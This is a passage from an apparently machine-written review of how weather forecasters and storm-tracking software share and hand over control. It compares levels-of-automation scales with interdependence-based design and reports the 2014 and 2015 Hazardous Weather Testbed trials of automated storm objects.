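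A forecaster could make a similar mistake with a storm object. They might correct the outline, believing they have taken it over, while the software still controls it. The correction looks right on the screen until the next automated update replaces it, and by then the forecaster may be working on another storm. The risk is greater if each attribute can have its own mode, because the forecaster has to remember five settings for every object.

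It also matters whether the forecaster or the software changes the mode. Forecasters who change it themselves know that it has changed, and usually why, but they have to recognize the need for a change and find time to make it, often when they are busiest. The software can change the mode without waiting for an overloaded forecaster, but the forecaster then has to notice the change and understand what the software did.

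In the second approach, which Cummings and colleagues call adaptive automation, the software might take on more work at a known busy point, when a model predicts that the operator will perform badly, or when physiological sensors suggest overload. It might also switch itself off for part of every hour to keep the operator in practice. They cite studies in which adaptive automation improved performance and awareness and reduced workload. But triggers set in advance may not suit unexpected events, and physiological readings are noisy and vary greatly between people. Cummings and colleagues leave open whether the person or the computer should decide when to switch.

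Bainbridge describes a 1979 experiment in which the computer took over decisions when an operator controlling manually had one other task waiting, or when an operator using an autopilot had three. In a warning office, a rule like this could take a storm away from a forecaster who is halfway through analysing it. Bainbridge notes that people need time to switch between monitoring and controlling even when they choose the moment, and that nobody knew how confusing they would find changes they did not control.

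Bainbridge quotes an earlier study in which operators let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Forecasters who take over their most dangerous storms behave in much the same way. This is another reason for caution, because adaptive automation usually assumes that busy people want to hand work to the computer.

Control by veto makes the problem harder, because the computer acts unless the person stops it. The Patriot air-defence system can wait for an operator to approve a launch or launch unless the operator objects. Cummings and colleagues write that the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the decision in the automatic mode. That is too short to sort out false targets or check whether an aircraft is friendly. Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft in March and April 2003, and investigators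 suspected problems with this mode. A warning that went out unless a forecaster objected would need a veto period long enough for the forecaster to examine the storm, and the delay would reduce the lead time.

### Why driving is a poor guide

The best-known take-over problem is that of drivers in partly automated cars, which at 100 km/h travel 28 metres for every second the driver hesitates. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies conflicted. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The meta-analysis covers workload, glances and distraction rather than the time drivers take to regain control, but these help determine how ready a driver is to do so.

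Take-over times from driving research, usually a matter of seconds, should not be used to set targets for forecasters. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, and the car responds immediately to braking or steering. A forecaster must infer a storm's state from several scans and may wait many minutes to learn whether the new forecast was right. Drivers can also often gain time by slowing down, which forecasters cannot do with a storm, although the last forecast remains on the map and may be good enough for a few minutes.

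A forecaster may also have to take over several storms at once, whereas a driver has only one car. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators who supervised 16 missiles performed worse and had poorer situation awareness than those who supervised 8 or 12, even though they gave only high-level instructions. Storms need different judgments, so 16 is not a limit for them, but a forecaster's attention is divided in the same way. If three storms need a forecaster at once and each take-over lasts four minutes, the last forecast will be ready after twelve minutes, by which time a storm moving at 50 km/h will have travelled 10 km.

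## From levels of automation to interdependence, 2011 to 2018

Most experiments on people taking over from automation compared one level of automation with another. While psychologists argued about the results, a group of robot designers, most of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), came to think that the scale of automation levels was the wrong design tool. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that designers who focus on how independent a machine should be tend to overlook what the machine and its users need from each other. Their examples are robots and drones, but co-author Robert Hoffman also studied weather forecasters, and Karstens and colleagues cite his later work when they call for forecaster-computer interdependence.

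### How a scale can mislead a designer

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels of automation for "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing an action and carrying it out. Later authors cut the original three-page table to a ten-line list and applied it to whole human-machine systems. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

A single scale also hides the difference between two meanings of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Tracking software might be able to follow an isolated storm for an hour without help, while office rules require a forecaster to approve every outline. No single level would describe this software, because it is high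 in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness.

Problems arise when what a machine is allowed to do doesn't match what it can do. People over-trust a machine if they let it act freely in situations it can't handle, and they under-rely on it if they hold it back from work it can do. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of the early Mars rovers, which NASA engineers controlled closely because a failure would have been so costly. With storms, the mismatch can change direction even if no one changes a setting. Requiring approval for every outline may be overcautious while a storm is isolated, but letting the same software publish freely may be reckless half an hour later, when several storms have merged into a line.

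The order of the levels is doubtful too. Johnson and colleagues point out that software has already made part of the decision if it filters the options and the user cannot see what it left out, even though collecting options seems less autonomous than selecting one. A display that lists only five of twelve storms may influence a forecaster's warnings more than one that shows all twelve and recommends a warning for one of them.

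The scale also treats work as a sequence of steps, although people and machines often work at the same time. At level 6, for example, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. The person must therefore watch and judge while the computer works, but the scale doesn't describe the person's work or the information it requires.

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. Bradshaw and colleagues quote its reasoning that a mission involves many changing functions, some simultaneous, and that people and computers can share each one differently at any moment. The same report prompted an earlier column by Hoffman and others on trust in automation. The retired officers, technologists and academics on the task force made the recommendation unanimously,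 which shows that experienced people found the levels unhelpful but doesn't test the levels themselves.

Giving each attribute of a storm object its own level on the scale would describe the division of work better, but it would still miss how the attributes affect one another. Suppose the software calculates a storm's motion from how far the centre of its outline moves between updates. A forecaster takes over the outline and redraws it, moving the centre 3 km south. At the next update, two minutes later, the software calculates a southward motion of 90 km/h, although the storm has not turned. The levels chosen for the outline and the motion are each sensible, but together they produce a false arrival time for every town in the area.

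### The work that automation adds

Bradshaw and colleagues also reject what they call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the work. When a machine does a task, a person still has to set its goals, monitor its progress and correct it, which requires different skills and not always fewer people. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, apply the same argument to military buyers who expect automation to reduce staffing, training and errors.

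Checking automated updates can add considerable work. If software updates eight storm objects every two minutes, it produces 240 updates an hour. A forecaster who spends five seconds checking each one will spend 20 minutes of every hour on checks. Drawing all the outlines by hand would take far longer, but the checks come as short interruptions and may teach the forecaster less about the storms.

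An organization may also use up the time it saves. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", which says that people use any improvement to work faster or take on more. If automated outlines save a minute per storm, an office might give each forecaster more storms or promise the public more frequent updates. A short trial would not show this effect, even if it showed a lower workload, because the office would not yet have had time to raise its demands.

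The column supports these points with a table from a 1997 handbook chapter that compares the claimed benefits of automation with the complications people met in practice. The table contains no measurements, so it cannot show how much work automation usually adds. In the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, workload tended to fall as automation increased, which suggests that the added work does not usually cancel out the savings, at least in laboratory tasks.

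### Required and optional interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the criticism into a design method in *Coactive Design*. They start from capacity, everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skill, resources and time. A person or machine that lacks part of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage these dependencies.

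Some of these relationships are required, because the activity cannot go ahead without them. A forecaster who had to redraw eight storms every two minutes would have 15 seconds for each, so even an expert would lack the capacity to do it alone. The software also depends on people, since it can't use a spotter's phone report of large hail until someone enters it.

Other relationships are optional. Software that can track a storm alone might do so more accurately if the forecaster tells it that the storm has begun to turn. The forecaster might eventually notice that an outline has jumped to another storm, but would notice sooner if the software flagged the jump. Johnson and colleagues think, based on their own observations, that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage these relationships, but they give no measurements.

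Getting help with a task can create further dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who needs a guide dog to get around safely, but then also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a forecaster who relies on software to maintain an outline needs a way to find out when the outline has gone wrong, which was unnecessary when the forecaster drew it by hand.

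To support these relationships, a joint system needs three properties:

- **Observability:** each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge available to the other. For example, the forecaster can see which radar scan an outline came from.
- **Predictability:** each party acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it. For example, the forecaster knows whether the next update will overwrite a correction.
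- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. For example, the forecaster can tell the software which half of a split storm to follow, and the software can draw the forecaster's attention to a doubtful outline.

All three properties apply in both directions between forecaster and computer. The detection algorithms at Norman fell short because forecasters could observe them but not direct them. Designers should also aim for enough of each property rather than as much as possible, since a forecaster who sees every calculation behind eight outlines will probably miss the one that matters.

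*Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter of a 2014 National Academies report, gives a similar list. It adds common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let people communicate in shorthand. It also notes that adaptive automation may become harder to predict the more it adjusts itself.

The chapter contrasts people, whose performance usually declines gradually, with automated systems, which tend to fail suddenly when overloaded. It therefore recommends that automation signal when it is nearing its limits, so that people can step in before it fails. This is good advice, but the contrast is less sharp for statistical software, which the chapter describes as often less brittle than software based on fixed rules. A storm outline can also go wrong by a kilometre at a time, with no obvious moment for a forecaster to take over.

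### Interdependence analysis of a storm's outline and track

*Coactive Design* includes a procedure called interdependence analysis. The designer divides a task into parts, lists what each part requires, and rates whether one party could do it reliably, with occasional errors, only partly, or not at all. The designer then rates whether the other party's help would be essential, improve reliability, improve efficiency, or add nothing. After swapping the roles and repeating the ratings, the designer chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

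The table applies this to keeping a storm's outline and track current. The ratings are illustrative and assume that one forecaster is handling eight storms and receives new data every two minutes.

| Part of the task | Software alone | Forecaster alone | Help worth supporting | What each must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the storm in new data | Usually reliable, less so when storms merge | Skilled, but short of time | Software drafts; forecaster corrects | Forecaster: the outline over the radar image. Software: the correction |
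| Match the outline to the earlier object | Unreliable when a storm splits or merges | Usually reliable after viewing several scans | Software flags doubtful matches; forecaster chooses | Forecaster: the old outline and the candidates. Software: the choice |
| Estimate speed and direction | Fast, but sensitive to changes in the outline's shape | Good at recognizing a turn, slower at measuring it | Software measures; forecaster adjusts | Forecaster: the past track and the new estimate. Software: the adjustment and how long it applies |
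| Check the result against the storm | Misses many of its own errors | Able, given time | Software lists the objects that changed most | Forecaster: the changes and the radar data. Software: which objects have had a check |
| Move the outline along its track between updates | Reliable | Far too slow | None needed | Forecaster: the time of the last data. Software: the current motion |

The second row shows how a designer turns ratings into a specification. A storm has split, and the software has two outlines that could continue the old object. If the designer wants the forecaster to help choose, the display must show the old outline and both candidates. The forecaster must know when the software will prompt for a choice and what it will do if none is made. The forecaster also needs a quick way to choose a candidate without losing their motion estimate or discussion text.

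Johnson and colleagues describe Fong's robot (2001), which sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot made its own decision. Similarly, if a forecaster did not answer in time, storm-tracking software could continue with the stronger half of the storm and mark the match as unconfirmed. The forecaster could then deal with a more urgent storm first, and anyone who looked at the object later would know that nobody had checked the match.

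Next, the designer has to examine how the new feature affects the rest of the forecaster's work. If each of the eight storms produces one doubtful match every 20 minutes, the forecaster gets 24 questions an hour, which take four minutes to answer at ten seconds each. But if the storms merge into a confused line and every update raises a question for every storm, answering them takes 40 minutes of each hour. A feature that helps with isolated storms could therefore overwhelm the forecaster when the software needs the most help. The designer might let the forecaster silence the questions for a group of storms, or take over the whole line as one object.

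The third row raises the question of how long the software should keep a forecaster's correction. A motion estimate that a forecaster enters at 4:10 p.m. may be wrong by 4:40. The software could keep the estimate until the forecaster releases it, discard it after a set time, or keep it and issue an alert when new data conflict with it. An alert protects against both a forgotten correction and an unexplained change, but it adds another interruption.

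### Evidence from a robot competition

The IHMC team used coactive design in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose and turn on a valve. IHMC won with 52 of 60 points, and the second-place team scored 39.

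The team's experience with the hose is particularly relevant to hand-over. The team first automated the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. The replay often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then let the operator preview each movement and play the sequence one step at a time. This exposed errors, but the operator still had to abandon the whole sequence to fix one. In the final version, the operator could pause, change, repeat or skip a step.

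Over five runs of the hose task, the operator used 50 such sequences, half of which ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another method. The operator could take control of one step and then let the automation continue, which is close to what Karstens and colleagues wanted for storm objects.

The robot couldn't recognize the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional display, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan. The virtual hose drifted as errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, and the operator dragged it back into place 34 times across the five runs.

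A storm tool could work in a similar way. If an outline lies 3 km too far north, the forecaster could drag it south, and the software could apply the same shift to later updates. The software would keep following the storm's changing shape, and the forecaster would not have to take full control of the outline. But if the next scan removed the original error, the shift would put the outline 3 km too far south, so the display would have to show that the correction was still active.

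The operator could also still move each of the robot's joints separately. Only about 1% of arm commands used this control, but without it the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. A designer who removes a manual editing function because forecasters seldom use it could therefore make a tool much less reliable.

The result is encouraging, but a competition does not isolate the effect of a design method. The teams differed in skill, software and priorities, and IHMC also put a lot of work into reliable walking. No team ran the same robot with and without support for interdependence, and the people who reported the result had invented the method. The operator also supervised only one robot and could pause it to think, whereas a forecaster with eight storms cannot pause any of them.

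### Expert forecasters and their computers

In *Minding the Weather*, Hoffman, LaDue and colleagues (2017) apply the idea of interdependence to forecasting. They ask whether a machine can imitate a forecaster and whether it can replace one, then devote a chapter to "Forecaster-Computer Interdependence". They draw on cognitive science, meteorology and computer science to argue that forecasting depends on people and technology together.

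Much of the evidence in *Minding the Weather* is about expertise. According to McCarthy's review, the book draws on studies that used the Critical Decision Method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult case, and concept maps, which are diagrams of how a person's ideas fit together. Expert forecasters remember many past cases, including their failures, and know what the users of their forecasts need. They also combine images from different times and heights into a picture of the atmosphere, even when some data are missing or contradictory. Forecasters who rely on models and rules of thumb develop less of this ability.

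Interviews reveal how experts think but not how much that thinking improves a forecast. Project Phoenix, an experiment by the Meteorological Service of Canada, provides more direct evidence. It found that forecasters had become too dependent on weather models and that their performance had suffered. After new training, they used the models in a more balanced way and performed better. This supports Snellman's view that forecasters need to practise their own analysis, although McCarthy, who reports the result, co-founded the project. Because the remedy was training, the experiment provides little evidence about how to design the software.

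The description on the book's cover goes further and states that human expertise will always be necessary. Studies of experts cannot establish this, because software doesn't have to reason like a forecaster to forecast equally well. MOS, for example, improved local forecasts by using statistics. To find out whether forecasters still add something, researchers have to compare forecasters using the software with the software alone, and repeat the comparison as the software improves. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that if an office expects its forecasters to step in, it has to maintain their expertise.

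Forecasters can use their expertise in a take-over only if the software gives them something to examine. Bradshaw and colleagues use "strong silent automation" to describe capable machines that don't show what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. Suppose a storm's probability rises from 30% to 70% while the forecaster is busy elsewhere. If the display showed only the new number, the forecaster would have to accept it or redo the analysis. If it also showed that most of the increase came from a radar estimate of hail, the forecaster could go straight to the hail core and check whether the estimate was plausible.

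Raw data did not help the students in Short's snowfall experiments, and an explanation may not always help forecasters. Designers would need to test explanations with wrong estimates as well as right ones, because an explanation that makes forecasters more confident in both would make the tool worse.

### The defence of levels

The best-known later version of the levels already avoids some of the faults that critics describe. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) let a designer choose a different level for each of four stages of work, from gathering information to carrying out an action. They then consider how the choice affects workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, how reliable the automation is, and the consequences of its errors. They also say that automation changes human activity rather than merely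 replacing it, which is the critics' main premise.

Levels of automation make designs easier to compare. One warning tool might analyse storms automatically but leave the warning to the forecaster, while another also drafts the warning. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same archived storms, each group using a different tool, make the analysis fail at the same moment, and measure how long the forecasters took to recover. A supporter of levels would have to predict before the trial which group would do worse, and that prediction could be wrong.

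David Kaber of North Carolina State University defended levels of automation in 2018, in the lead paper of a journal issue about them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who wrote a reply, Kaber argued that levels are handy and researchers should not discard them before they have a replacement. He pointed to the levels of driving automation adopted by SAE, an engineering standards body, as a sign that practitioners find levels useful. He admitted that experiments had produced conflicting results, but thought more detailed models would predict performance better.

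Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detailed models would help, because such models need more data on human performance. They quoted a 1985 warning that the necessary data did not exist and probably never would. They also noted that SAE's scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both can control a car. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence that engineers in different industries disagree about the value of levels.

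Kaber's best point is about what would replace levels of automation. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues claimed that interdependence has a great deal of predictive power, and by 2018 members of the IHMC group were proposing interdependence analysis as a way to decide what to automate. But the analysis does not predict how many seconds a take-over will last or how many errors people will make. Failed predictions damaged the case for levels. Interdependence analysis has had no such failures, partly because it makes few predictions that an experiment could contradict. Jamieson and Skraaning reject levels, but they also warn against relying on teamwork or trust as the only explanation of how people work with automation.

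### Using the two tools to design a hand-over

A storm object has five attributes. If either the forecaster or the software can maintain each one, there are 2⁵, or 32, ways to divide the work, and a four-level scale covers only four of them. It is feasible to test four arrangements with a small group of forecasters, but probably not all 32. If the software lets forecasters take over attributes separately, though, they will also use arrangements that nobody has tested.

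Levels of automation are therefore most useful for choosing which arrangements to compare, and they give the designer little guidance about moving from one to another. An instruction to switch from automated to manual control does not specify whether the forecaster's earlier motion estimate is kept, whether the screen shows what changed in the last twenty minutes, or whether the next update will overwrite the forecaster's work.

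Interdependence analysis is much better at identifying these details, because the designer has to ask what each party needs at every step. But the answers depend on the designer's ratings. A designer who wrongly believes that storm tracking is reliable will see no need to show alternative matches, and the analysis will not reveal the mistake. The designer should check the ratings by running the tracker on archived storms and counting how often it fails, especially when storms split or merge.

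Neither tool determines who in an office should take over. Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation in nuclear plants, and they found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. A warning office has the same problem when a storm crosses from one forecaster's sector into another's. The interdependence analysis table can include a column for a second forecaster, but the office still has to decide whose correction counts if the two disagree.

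Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that when people and machines work together closely enough, the idea of handing over a task stops making sense. This is partly true of a storm object, since the forecaster can adjust its motion while the software redraws its outline. But the public can receive only one outline and one arrival time, so the tool needs a rule for whose version goes out. Researchers could test such a rule by splitting an archived storm without telling the forecasters beforehand, timing how long they take to publish a correct outline, and checking whether the software has kept it at the next update.

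## The first tests of shared control over storm forecasts, 2014 and 2015

In the spring of 2014, researchers asked National Weather Service forecasters to create and maintain storm objects under conditions close to those of their normal work. A year later, they added automated objects that forecasters could accept, change or reject. Both tests took place in the Hazardous Weather Testbed, a NOAA facility in Norman, Oklahoma, where forecasters try experimental tools on archived and live storms. Karstens and colleagues (2018) describe four levels of automation that resulted from the second test.

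### Three weeks each spring

Each year's test ran in the afternoons and evenings for three weeks in May and early June. On the first four days of each week, forecasters worked on one archived event, which the researchers replayed as if it were live, and one live event. They spent most of the first day learning the tool. On the fifth day, they filled in a survey and discussed the week as a group.

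The archived events let the researchers show the same storms to different forecasters. In 2014 they used storms near Dallas and Fort Worth from June 2012 and near Springfield, Missouri, from August 2013. In 2015 they used storms near Aberdeen, South Dakota, from May 2010 and near Omaha, Nebraska, from June 2014. Live storms did not allow that comparison, but the researchers could not choose ones that suited the tool, because nobody knew how the storms would develop.

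Forecasters analysed the storms on their standard radar display and made their forecasts in a web-based prototype. The prototype was part of Forecasting a Continuum of Environmental Threats (FACETs), which Karstens, Smith and colleagues (2014) describe in *Prototype Tool Development for Creating Probabilistic Hazard Information for Severe Convective Phenomena* as a vision for the next generation of watches and warnings.

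The prototype logged what forecasters did, and researchers also used cameras and screen recordings. Forecasters thought aloud while researchers took notes. After each session, the forecasters rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that scores six dimensions from 0 to 100. A log can show that a forecaster deleted an object after eight seconds, but not why. Thinking aloud can supply the reason, though it may also slow people down.

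Between rounds, the researchers redesigned the tool using the logs and the discussions. This method, which they call practitioner's cycles, is meant to take a tool from a proof of concept to a prototype mature enough to test in a real office, a step at which many projects fail. Because the tool, the storms and most of the forecasters changed from year to year, a difference between 2014 and 2015 rarely has a single explanation. Karstens and colleagues accept this limitation because they put realism first, and they treat many of their findings as hypotheses for later, more controlled experiments. Six forecasters a year are also too few to represent the staff of 122 offices, although the researchers tried to compensate by recruiting people from different regions and with different experience.

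### The 2014 test and the limit of four or five storms

Six forecasters took part in the 2014 test, two each week. They forecast tornadoes, hail, wind and lightning, mostly by hand. The only automated objects were for hail, and these appeared on the map as points rather than outlines.

Forecasters learned the tool quickly. They needed between 30 seconds and two minutes to create a forecast, and this time fell as the week went on. Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues report in *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* (2014) that workload was "a non-issue" as long as a forecaster had no more than about four or five hazards to follow, or the storm was "well-behaved".

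The time needed to create forecasts suggests why the limit was about there. Five forecasts at 30 seconds each take two and a half minutes, which leaves some time to study the radar before the next full scan. At two minutes each, they take ten minutes, and the first storm, if it is moving at 50 km/h, has travelled more than 8 km by then. Updates are usually faster than new forecasts, but a storm that keeps splitting or changing direction needs more updates.

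Under the existing system, a forecaster who is unsure about a storm must either issue a warning or issue nothing. With the new method, the forecaster can issue a 20% probability and raise it later. Forecasters liked this, and said they thought more about storm structure and less about "polygonology", their word for the craft of drawing warning polygons. But they also had more storms to forecast, because storms too weak for a warning now needed forecasts. They therefore wanted algorithms to supply a first guess, especially when an event included several kinds of storm that were changing in complicated ways.

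### How automated and human forecasts compared

In a more controlled comparison during the 2014 test, forecasters issued ordinary warnings with the standard software in one session and probabilistic forecasts with the prototype in another. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2015) reports the scores for two severe hail events. The probabilistic forecasts were more skilful than the warnings and were reliable at low probabilities.

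Reliability here means that the stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If forecasters give 100 storms a 20% chance of severe hail, about 20 should produce it. If 35 do, the probabilities were too low, and if five do, they were too high. Reliability alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who knew that one storm in five turns severe could assign 20% to every storm and be perfectly reliable without helping anyone decide which town to alert.

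Karstens and colleagues (2018) also compare automated and human forecasts in their review of the 2014 results. The automated guidance had the potential to be more reliable and to produce a smaller false-alarm area, which is the ground inside a forecast that the hazard never reaches. But it did worse on traditional verification measures, such as probability of detection.

These results can occur together because the warned area in a probabilistic forecast depends on the probability threshold someone chooses for scoring. Everything above the threshold counts as warned. Suppose a forecast covers 1,000 km² and severe hail falls on 200 km², of which 180 km² are inside the forecast area. If the whole forecast area counts as the warning, the false-alarm area is 820 km². If only the part above 40% counts, the warning might shrink to 400 km² and contain 130 km² of the hail. The false-alarm area then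 falls to 270 km², but the hail area outside the warning rises from 20 to 70 km², and any hail report from there counts as a miss.

The 2015 evaluation found this pattern as the threshold rose, and attributed the weaker scores to a scoring method that was not designed for probabilities. This reasonably explains the effect of the threshold, but it is less convincing as a defence of the automated forecasts, because failing to warn a town about hail is a real failure however the forecast is scored. Two hail events are also too few to establish how large these differences are, or whether they hold for wind and tornadoes.

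The comparison supported a division of work in which software drafts a forecast and a person checks it. A poster for a laboratory review, *Prototype Development for Creating Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI) for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Rothfusz and colleagues, 2015), lists a need for reliable first-guess guidance, an automatically produced draft that the forecaster may accept, change or block.

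### How ProbSevere makes a storm object

In the 2015 test, the draft severe-thunderstorm forecasts came from ProbSevere. It starts with a map that combines data from many radars and shows the strongest echo at any height above each point. Software outlines the areas that look like separate storms and compares these outlines with those from the previous map. If an outline matches an earlier one, it keeps that storm's identification number. Otherwise, it gets a new one.

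The statistical model then rates each storm. It uses satellite data, which can show a cloud growing quickly, sometimes before it has a strong radar echo, and radar data, which measure the storm itself. It also uses the Rapid Refresh weather model, which describes the surrounding air, because the same echo is more worrying where conditions favour severe storms. In the 2015 version, the rating was the probability of severe weather in the next 60 minutes.

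Another program turned each outline and probability into a forecast that the prototype could display. Karstens, Kingfield and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Hazard Information Processing System (PHIPS)* that in 2015 the program could cover an area of 6 degrees of latitude by 8 degrees of longitude, or roughly 670 km on each side over the central United States. The researchers could move this area wherever storms were likely.

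The drafts described the present better than the future. ProbSevere gave a single probability for the coming hour and did not specify when the danger would peak, so the prototype assumed by default that the probability would decline in a straight line. A young storm at 40% would therefore appear to be weakening from the moment the forecaster opened it, even if radar showed signs that it would be far more dangerous in 20 minutes. A forecaster who recognized those signs had good reason to keep the outline and redraw the trend.

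### The four levels

*Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2015 prototype, which let forecasters allow or deny each automated object, or override individual attributes, including how long the forecast lasted. They could also hide objects in bulk with a slider that had one handle for low probabilities and one for high. A forecaster with 30 objects on the map might hide everything below 20% to concentrate on the rest, but could then be late to notice that a hidden storm was getting stronger.

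After watching forecasters use these controls, the researchers identified four preferred ways of working and arranged them as levels.

| Level | Geometry | Other attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Forecaster maintains all of them | A forecaster draws a tornado object from scratch |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | Software maintains at least one | A forecaster redraws the outline but keeps the automated probability |
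| 3. Automated geometry | Software | Forecaster maintains at least one | The software updates the outline while the forecaster writes the text |
| 4. Automated forecast | Software | Software maintains all of them | A weak storm that no forecaster has edited |

Levels 2 and 3 each cover 15 of the 32 possible ways to divide the five attributes between forecaster and software. A forecaster recorded at level 3 could therefore have corrected one word of the discussion or rewritten everything except the outline.

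Geometry makes a sensible boundary because it goes out of date fastest. A paragraph about a growing hail core may stay accurate for 15 minutes, but the outline is wrong as soon as the storm departs from its forecast motion. If a forecaster takes over an outline and enters a speed of 50 km/h for a storm moving at 60, the outline will be 2.5 km behind the storm after 15 minutes. With the same speed error, software that redraws the outline every two minutes would let it fall only about 330 metres behind before correcting it. A forecaster who takes over the geometry therefore has to keep updating it, which is mostly unnecessary for the text.

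In 2015 forecasters could commit to maintaining an object's outline themselves without realizing it. The prototype had no switch for control of the geometry. It set an object to level 2 or 3 depending on whether the forecaster had adjusted its shape or position on the map. Karstens and colleagues (2018) observed that this was not intuitive. It could also cause mode errors, because a forecaster who adjusted an outline slightly might still assume that the software was maintaining it.

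James and colleagues, who studied the 2016 test, define level 3 more narrowly. In their version, the software controls the motion vector and duration as well as the size and shape, and the forecaster can override only the rest. The difference affects the common case in which a forecaster leaves the outline to the software but corrects the storm's speed. Karstens and colleagues would count that forecast as level 3, but James and colleagues would count it as level 2. The narrower definition has the advantage of keeping everything that determines the arrival time under one party's control, while the broader one lets the forecaster correct a bad speed estimate without redrawing the storm.

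### How forecasters used automation in 2015

The six forecasters in the 2015 test made about 60% of their forecasts manually and the rest at levels 2 and 3.

These percentages leave out level 4, so they cover only the forecasts that people worked on, not everything on the map. They also combine severe thunderstorms with tornadoes, although forecasters used automation more for severe thunderstorms and very little for tornadoes. For example, if half of the forecasts had been for tornadoes and 90% of those had been manual, only 30% of the severe thunderstorm forecasts would have been manual. The overall manual share of 60% is therefore a poor guide to how useful forecasters found ProbSevere.

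Forecasters did some of the manual work to correct for faults in the tracking software, which sometimes lost a storm from one update to the next or merged its object with another. They tended to respond by taking control of the object, moving it from level 3 to level 2 or 1. This removed the error but brought back the workload problem of 2014, because they then had to maintain each of these objects themselves. The researchers did not develop a way to repair broken tracks until the following year.

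Karstens and colleagues (2018) attribute the differences between years mainly to the tools, because the ProbSevere guidance changed little. Use of automation rose steeply after 2015, which fits this explanation, although the forecasters and storms also changed. Either way, the 2015 figure does not establish that forecasters have a fixed preference for manual work.

Ten emergency managers also took part in 2015, using the forecasts to make simulated decisions, and their presence changed how forecasters spent their time. Creation times no longer fell during the week as they had in 2014, but forecasters wrote longer discussions as the week went on. They added timestamped notes to the earlier ones, so that each object built up a history of the storm. Forecasters were probably still getting faster with the tool but using the time they saved to explain more, so creation times alone would understate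 their improvement.

The emergency managers received probabilities but no warnings that year, and they tried to work out a yes-or-no answer themselves. This could have shifted control in a way nobody intended, because if a manager decided to sound the sirens at 50%, an automated object that no forecaster had examined could set them off. The researchers brought back explicit warnings for the next test and let forecasters decide which objects should have one.

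### Why tornado forecasts stayed manual

In 2015, software created the automated tornado objects from azimuthal shear rather than from ProbSevere. Azimuthal shear measures how sharply the wind towards or away from a radar changes between neighbouring directions. If the wind blows towards the radar at 20 m/s at one point and away from it at 20 m/s one kilometre to the side, the shear is 40 m/s over 1,000 metres, or 0.04 per second. High values often indicate rotation, so they are a natural starting point for finding tornadoes.

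The software found too many areas of rotation. Rotation is much more common than tornadoes, and each area of strong shear could produce another draft forecast. Some of the automated areas were also too small to be useful. Forecasters deleted the tornado objects and started again by hand, and they recommended that tornado forecasts remain manual.

An automated draft saves time only if correcting it is quicker than starting from nothing. With a dozen ordinary thunderstorms on the map, even rough outlines can spare the forecaster a lot of drawing. A forecaster with two tornadic storms has little drawing to avoid, and first has to decide which of the many automated objects to keep. Forecasters would also want to examine the wind data for any possible tornado themselves, because the consequences of an error are so serious. After doing so, they know where the rotation is and can draw it.

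Karstens and colleagues (2018) support the recommendation by counting how many tornado warnings local offices have in effect at once. When they took the peak number in each office's area, about 93% of the peaks were four warnings or fewer, and about 97% were five or fewer. Forecasters in 2014 said they could handle close to that many hazards, and those in the 2016 test also told James and colleagues they could handle four or five. One person could therefore probably maintain all the tornado objects manually on most tornado days.

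Karstens and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is less exact than it looks. Under the proposed system, forecasters would also issue tornado probabilities for storms that do not yet warrant a warning, so there would be more objects than there are warnings today. The objects can also be smaller. James and colleagues found that forecasters often drew a separate tornado object around each area of rotation, where a single conventional warning might have covered more than one.

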